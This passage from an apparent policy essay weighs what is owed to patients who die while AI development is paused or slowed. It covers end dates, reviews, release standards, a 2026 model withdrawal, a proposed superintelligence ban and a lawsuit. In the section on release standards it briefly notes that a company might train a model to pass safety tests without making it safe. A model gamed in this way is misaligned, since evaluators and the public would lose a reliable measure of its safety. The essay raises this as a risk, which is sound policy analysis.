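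Companies that slow down together therefore owe more than a company that slows down alone. They should publish their agreement, limit it to dangerous work and leave prices out of it. They also shouldn't profit from slowing down. If a joint slowdown saved four companies $5 billion each, they could put the $20 billion into clinical trials or computing power for medical researchers. This wouldn't compensate everyone the delay harmed, but it would remove one reason to agree to an unnecessary delay.

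### Whether a pause would end

Amodei wants to slow AI without stopping it, but many supporters of restriction want a complete pause. Their opponents fear a pause would never end. Bostrom lists several other ways a pause could go wrong. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. Computing power may also accumulate during the pause, so that AI advances more abruptly afterwards.

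Even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent matters a great deal to people now alive. In the earlier example, the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Suppose also that a successful launch would save everyone still alive from disease and old age, which is the most generous assumption. Launching after a two-year pause would then save about 208 million more people than launching immediately, even after subtracting the 124 million who would die during the pause. A 3% chance that the pause never ends would cancel that gain.

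A permanent pause would also harm people who would gain from a temporary one. The woman with the nerve disease dies before the cure whether the pause lasts two years or forever. The healthy 25-year-old benefits from a two-year pause, but if it never ends, he loses the cures he will need at eighty. Young people who support a pause therefore have a strong personal interest in making sure it can end.

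In November 2026 some opponents of a pause argued that it would end the investment boom in AI, and that development wouldn't restart. AI companies pay for data centres and training largely with money from investors who expect rapid growth. If a pause destroyed that expectation, investors might put their money elsewhere and engineers would find other work. When the pause ended, companies could legally continue but might not be able to afford to.

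The small slowdowns of 2026 didn't have that effect. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news of its delay and 14-day wait, Parekh notes. In September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors while postponing a public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu. But investors' tolerance for six weeks might not extend to two years. A pause would also leave a company dependent on the models it already sells, whereas pacing lets it keep releasing better ones.

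Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, thinks a permanent stop is unlikely, and she is probably right. If investors left, the trained models and published research would still exist, and computing power would probably keep getting cheaper. A second attempt could therefore cost less than the first, and many countries and companies would have a reason to make one. Investors lost fortunes when the internet boom collapsed in 2000, but the cables stayed in the ground and the internet kept growing.

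But even a temporary stop can be disastrous for the people waiting. American power companies ordered no new reactors for about thirty years after 1978, mostly because of rising costs and weak demand. They had the engineers and the designs, and no law forbade them to build. If AI stalled for that long, most people now over sixty would die before it resumed.

### End dates, reviews and release standards

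Some past pauses ended. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. They met at Asilomar in California the following year and agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume. By 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by genetically modified bacteria. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause in December 2017 after writing rules for reviewing such experiments. But none of the eight reactors covered by Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 ever restarted.

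In the first two cases, scientists or officials used the pause to write rules for resuming the work, while in Germany, Parliament used it to write a law for closing the reactors. Three cases can't prove much, but they suggest that people who want a pause to be temporary should plan before it begins how it will end.

An end date would help patients plan. Someone with three years to live who knew that a pause would end in 18 months might accept a gruelling treatment that could keep her alive a little longer. If the danger were still too high when the date arrived, the people in charge would have to extend the pause or let companies launch an unsafe system. If they extended it, she would have suffered through the treatment because of what they had told her, and her complaint would be much like that of the German companies that had invested because of the state's promises. So nobody should announce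 a firm date without intending to keep it.

Regular reviews would deal with uncertainty better than a fixed pause. In November 2026 Bostrom favoured pacing but warned against even one day of needless delay, and a fixed pause could easily cause many. If the danger had fallen far enough after 14 months, a two-year pause would last ten months too long, and about 52 million people would die in that time. With a review every three months, the pause would end in month 15, and about five million would die in the unnecessary month. AI could have saved only some of these people, but the share would be roughly the same in both cases.

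The reviewers would need criteria, which a published release standard would provide. The standard would also give companies a reason to do the safety work sooner, and it would let a safe medical system go ahead while a more dangerous general one waited. But a company might train its model to pass the tests without making it safe, and a badly written standard might be impossible to meet. Adding a review date would reduce the second problem, because anyone who wanted to continue the pause would have to name the unmet requirement and explain why it still mattered.

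The companies shouldn't do these reviews themselves. A company that was behind would want to resume too early, and the leader might want to keep everyone waiting. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would be a better choice, because they would know the systems from the inside and gain nothing from either outcome. According to Constantin, Anthropic lets its evaluators publish their findings. If every company in a joint slowdown did the same, patients and their doctors could see which dangers remained and object if the companies kept waiting after the evaluators found no reason to.

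## A withdrawn model and a proposed ban: whether a lawful decision cancels what is owed

Unlike a company, a government that slows AI can tell patients that the proper authority made the decision. Under premise 5 of the compensation argument, that authority doesn't cancel what the people who impose a delay owe. In 2026 Americans tried to use public authority against advanced AI in three ways. The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models, two members of Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and four nonprofits asked a judge to stop the leading companies from building new models.

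### Nineteen days in June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on the most advanced AI models. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order required national security agencies to build a classified test of what models can do in cyberattacks and to design a system through which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model needed attention. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models came back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

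The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. But according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the government revoked public access to Fable 5, so Americans lost it too. Export rules can easily have this effect because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A company that doesn't know its users' nationalities may therefore have to block everyone.

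The department's power over exports comes mainly from a 2018 law that Congress wrote for technology with both civilian and military uses. An elected legislature had therefore authorised this general kind of restriction but had never voted on this one. The law also exempts most export decisions from the usual requirements that an agency invite public comments and defend its reasons in court. Before the withdrawal, Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* had criticised the administration for relying on "broad executive discretion".

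The model was withdrawn over security fears, but the public had little means of judging whether those fears were justified. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* carried the suspicion that officials weren't seriously worried about the model and were punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits to its military use. That suspicion may be unfair, but the administration did little to dispel it. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration declined to publish its voluntary framework after reportedly finishing it in August.

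There is no sign that the government compensated anyone. Anthropic lost nineteen days of business from its best products, and its customers lost tools they were already using. The woman with the fatal nerve disease probably lost nothing, because Fable 5 was of little use for biology at first. She could lose a great deal under a similar order lasting two years, and she would have no better chance to object to it than she had to this one.

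### What the bill would forbid

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would stop much more AI for much longer. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes its main terms. The bill would permanently ban building or deploying any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also immediately pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules, and companies would then need a charter from it to build or sell advanced AI. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

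The bill also bans developing, deploying, possessing or funding systems with any of six "precursor" traits, whatever their makers intend. One of these traits is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors say that today's models can automate such research, so Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) concludes that the bill would outlaw AI already in use.

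If Reason is right, the bill would take away models that researchers rely on now, as well as delaying future benefits to patients. Pierson's students might have to go back to writing their own code. Taking away a working tool is closer to removing the seal from McMahan's cracked pipe than to declining to invent something, so the people who depended on the tool would have a stronger claim.

Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But neither the sponsors' one-page summary nor the press accounts of the bill mention an exemption for medicine. The computing threshold would spare many medical tools. ESM3, a large model for designing proteins, took about 10²⁴ operations to train in 2024, a tenth of the limit. However,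 the bill also forbids AI that can help people design biological weapons, and a good protein-design tool might be able to do that however small it was. Sanders and Casar write in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might let some of these tools back into use.

The same summary and press accounts mention no payment, research fund or other help for people who lose by the delay. Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF (2026), objected on their behalf, calling a ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower families' costs.

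The pause has no end date, and the condition for ending it is a bad one because a president who disliked the new department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. From January 2017, the board that decides federal employees' final appeals went more than five years without enough members to decide any. About 300 million people would die worldwide during a pause that long. Regular reviews would protect patients much better.

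Unlike the June withdrawal, the bill gives people a chance to ask for such changes. Its sponsors have said publicly that they want to stop companies from building "machines humans cannot control" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Patients' groups can lobby for an exemption, legislators have to vote by name, and voters can remove them. The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Since then Democrats have won the midterm elections, and Casar has called for a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support that bill.

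### One judge in San Francisco

On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a state judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Seven weeks earlier, one plaintiff, the Alliance for Secure AI, had declined to endorse the Sanders bill because it wanted "a more measured approach".

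The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on statements by the companies and their leaders. These include Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the complaint calls unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. The day after the suit began, no court had ruled on these claims and no company had filed a response.

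A court has to hear both sides and explain its decision, and the losing side can appeal. But this court's judges answer to about half a million San Francisco voters, and an order halting the five companies could affect patients everywhere. No patient is a party to the case. Patients' groups could ask to submit arguments, as they did in the Abigail Alliance case, and a judge might have a legal reason to listen, because some California courts decide whether a business practice is unfair by weighing its harm against its usefulness.

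Courts also have a rule about paying for delay. In California, someone who obtains an injunction before trial must normally guarantee to cover the other side's losses if it turns out the judge shouldn't have granted it. English judges consider whether such a promise should protect third parties too. In a patent dispute, for instance, it can cover the health service, which pays more while an injunction keeps a cheaper copy of a drug off the market. This is a useful precedent for patients because it allows people outside the case to be compensated for delay. But it applies only to mistaken delays and covers only financial losses, not lost years of life.

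The table rates the three attempts by how well they serve people who would lose by the delay.

| | Public reasons | Accountability | Reversibility | Voice for those who lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June withdrawal | poor | poor | good | almost none |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | good | good | poor | fair for Americans, none for foreigners |
| November lawsuit | good | fair | fair | poor |

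The withdrawal does worst on every criterion except reversibility. Officials who can act without explaining themselves can also change their minds quickly. A patient with three years to live might reasonably prefer a badly explained order that lasts nineteen days to a carefully debated law that lasts five years.

### What losing a vote settles

Suppose a country has ten million adults, one million of them old or seriously ill. After a public debate in which patients testify, parliament votes for a two-year delay with the support of the healthy majority. The delay lowers everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by two percentage points. However, 60,000 of the old and ill will die of diseases that AI would have cured in time, which raises their average risk of dying by six points. The country has good reason to choose the delay, since it saves 200,000 adults on average and leads to 60,000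 deaths. But only the healthy are better off, because the average risk of dying for the old and ill rises by four points overall.

Some people would say the vote settles whether anything is owed. Nearly every law leaves somebody worse off than another law would have, and if everyone on the losing side could claim compensation, governments could hardly change anything. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in 2006 that when people disagree about rights, majority voting is the fairest way to decide because it gives each person's opinion equal weight. Parliament can also vote on compensation. If it listens to the patients and rejects a fund, a court that ordered one anyway would be putting the opinion of a few judges above everyone else's.

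This is a strong argument about who should decide, but a weaker argument that nothing is owed afterwards. If four flatmates vote to hold a party, the one who voted against it has to put up with the noise. But if the guests break her laptop, the others should replace it even though the vote was fair. Whether a delayed cure is more like the noise or the laptop depends on premise 3, which a vote doesn't settle. Parliament may have the final say on compensation and still get it wrong, especially when most of the people voting would have to pay for it.

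People usually accept losing a vote partly because they expect to win others. The young can accept a generous pension law because they will be old one day. But if today's healthy majority votes to delay a cure, its members will have the cure when they grow old, and many of the people they outvoted will be dead by then.

Waldron's argument does help in a different way, by distinguishing the people who lose a vote from the people whose rights are at stake in it. He thinks the tyranny of the majority is a serious worry mainly when they are the same people. They are the same in the imaginary country but may not be in the United States, where the oldest respondents were the most supportive when researchers asked about a pause in 2023. If most of the old and ill vote for a delay, it is harder to accuse the healthy of forcing it on them, although those who voted against it could still ask for compensation.

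### Land taken for a road

When a government takes a farmer's field to build a road, the farmer can't refuse to sell. But the US Constitution entitles the farmer to "just compensation", even if the vote to build the road was fair and the road is badly needed. The farmer doesn't have to show that the government did anything wrong. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court explained that the government shouldn't force a few people to bear burdens that the public ought in fairness to share.

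The same reasoning applies to the imaginary country. If parliament paid each of the million old and ill people $6,000, the payments would cost each healthy adult about $670, which is cheap for a two-point reduction in the risk of dying.

But when the government takes property, American law compensates the owner and very few of the other people who lose. During the First World War, the government took a steel company's entire output for a year. Omnia, a firm with a contract to buy some of that steel cheaply, sued for its lost profit. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 1923 because the government had taken the steel and not the contract, holding that "frustration and appropriation are essentially different things". A patient who expected medicine from a restricted AI company is in a worse position than Omnia because she has no contract.

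The law also protects people less against delays than against permanent losses. In the early 1980s, a planning agency halted construction around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked out how to keep the water clean. Landowners asked for compensation, and in 2002 the Supreme Court held that a temporary ban doesn't automatically require it. The Court feared that having to pay for every delay would push officials into hasty decisions. Haste would be far more dangerous if it led officials to let a company launch a superintelligence. But the Court also thought a temporary ban was less likely to single out a few owners for a special burden, and a delay to AI puts a special burden on people who are dying.

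Governments sometimes compensate people for physical harm from a good policy. Since 1988 the United States has paid people injured by routine vaccines, using a tax of 75 cents on most doses (and more on combined vaccines). A family receives $250,000 for a death without having to prove that anyone was careless. For certain injuries that appear soon after vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine was the cause. Hardly anyone takes these payments to mean that the vaccination was wrong. Through the tax, people whom vaccines make safer compensate the few who are injured.

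Vaccine injury compensation is a better model for an AI fund than the payment for land, because it covers loss of life and avoids the problem of proof. But a patient who dies waiting for a cure was already ill, unlike a child injured by a vaccine, who was healthy. The payments for land and vaccines show that a lawful decision can leave a debt, as premise 5 says, but not that delaying a cure creates one.

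### Deaths that a majority may impose

Some people would go further and say that a majority has no right to impose deaths on a minority without providing for that minority. If they are right, a delay without such provision is illegitimate, so a dying man might be entitled to use a banned model, and officials might have no right to punish the doctor who ran it for him. If the delay is legitimate but leaves a debt, patients must obey the law and can ask for payment.

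The best case for this view starts from why a majority has authority. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argued in 2004 that people should obey democratic decisions because a democracy publicly treats its citizens as equals, and that a democracy loses this authority if it violates that equality. A parliament that accepts 60,000 deaths to make everyone else safer, and won't consider helping the people who will die, seems to treat their lives as less important.

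Conscription is a good comparison. Voters who are too old to fight may send the young to their deaths, but democracies that do this usually pay pensions to the wounded and to soldiers' widows, and people would be outraged if the payments stopped. It also matters whether the people being drafted have a say. For most of the Vietnam War, the United States could draft a man at 18 but didn't have to let him vote until he was 21. It lowered the voting age nationally in 1971, after years of complaints about this gap.

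But governments also make decisions that kill people without providing for the victims, and few people think these decisions lack authority. Charles Farmer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated in 2019 that higher speed limits had killed nearly 37,000 Americans over 25 years. Nobody compensated their families for these deaths. One difference is that almost everyone travels by road, so the people who bear the danger also save time. The view is more plausible if it covers only large risks that fall on people who get little in return. Even then, it can't always be right. If a country had spent all its money on a famine and had to delay AI to avoid a one-in-ten chance of extinction, the lack of a fund for patients would hardly entitle its citizens to ignore the delay.

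A narrower version of the claim is consistent with these cases. Parliament should do what it reasonably can for the people it asks to wait, and the smaller the burden of helping them, the worse it is to refuse. Holding a hearing is almost no burden, and exempting a medical system that safety evaluators have already cleared is only slightly more of one. Paying everyone cash is more expensive. A parliament that offered less than patients wanted would still have authority to impose the delay.

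### People who had no vote to lose

A fair vote among Americans doesn't settle what is owed to a patient in Nigeria. She can't have agreed to abide by the result, and she will never be able to vote with a winning majority. The United States could reply that every country decides what its own companies may make without asking foreigners. That is a good reply when Congress regulates American cars, but it is less convincing when the government deliberately restricts what people elsewhere may have, as it did in June. Sanders and Casar also want the United States to use export controls and international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

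The law on land protects foreigners better because the right to compensation has never depended on having a vote. In 1931 the Supreme Court held that a Russian company had the same right to compensation as an American one after the US government took over its contracts for two ships. But those ships were being built in the United States. The patient in Nigeria owns nothing there, so she would again have to rely on the reason behind the rule, which is that it is fair to share the burden.

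Fairness on this scale would be expensive. If one in ten of the roughly 7.9 billion people outside the United States were old or ill, paying each of them $6,000 would cost about $4.7 trillion, or two-thirds of what the US federal government spends in a year. Americans shouldn't have to pay all of it, because healthy people everywhere would be safer. But the average share would be about $670 per person, which is more than many healthy Nigerians could afford, so most of the money would have to come from rich countries. Those countries have never paid nearly that much in foreign aid, and a much smaller programme of medicines for the poorest patients is the most anyone could realistically expect.

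The view that a majority must provide for the people it lets die has a further problem abroad, because American voters aren't a majority of the people affected. They can at most claim authority over American companies. If that is enough to justify stopping a dangerous launch, the duty to foreign patients is to limit the delay and let them have whatever is safe. An American law that let Ohio hospitals use cleared medical systems but banned their export to Lagos would violate even this limited duty, unless the export itself was dangerous.

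### If Congress does nothing

Letting companies go ahead at full speed is also a choice that may kill people, and it scores badly on some of the same tests. Trump has said publicly that the United States must win the race, but that doesn't explain how much danger is acceptable. Congress hasn't voted on the matter, so nobody has to defend a vote. The government could still restrict AI next year, provided nothing irreversible happens first. Foreigners have even less say than Americans, although a catastrophe would kill them too.

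If the old and ill were the majority in the imaginary country and voted for an immediate launch, four million healthy people would face a risk of dying in a catastrophe that is two percentage points higher, despite having voted against it. Anyone who thinks the outvoted patients were owed nothing because they lost the vote must think the same about these healthy people. Anyone who wanted the healthy to compensate the patients should want the patients, or the companies that profit from the launch, to compensate the healthy before the launch.

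If a majority may not impose deaths without providing for the victims, a launch is harder to justify than a delay. A government can offer people who would die during a delay a place in a clinical trial, a better chance of an ordinary treatment or money for their families. It can do very little for people who might die in an extinction except make it less likely. So on this view, a majority in favour of speed would owe them safety work, which takes time.

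If launching a fatal system is worse than permitting the launch, people who feel endangered have a reason to sue companies instead of Congress. The four nonprofits in San Francisco have done so. Like the dying patients who sued the FDA two decades earlier, they want the court to change what happens next, not to award compensation.
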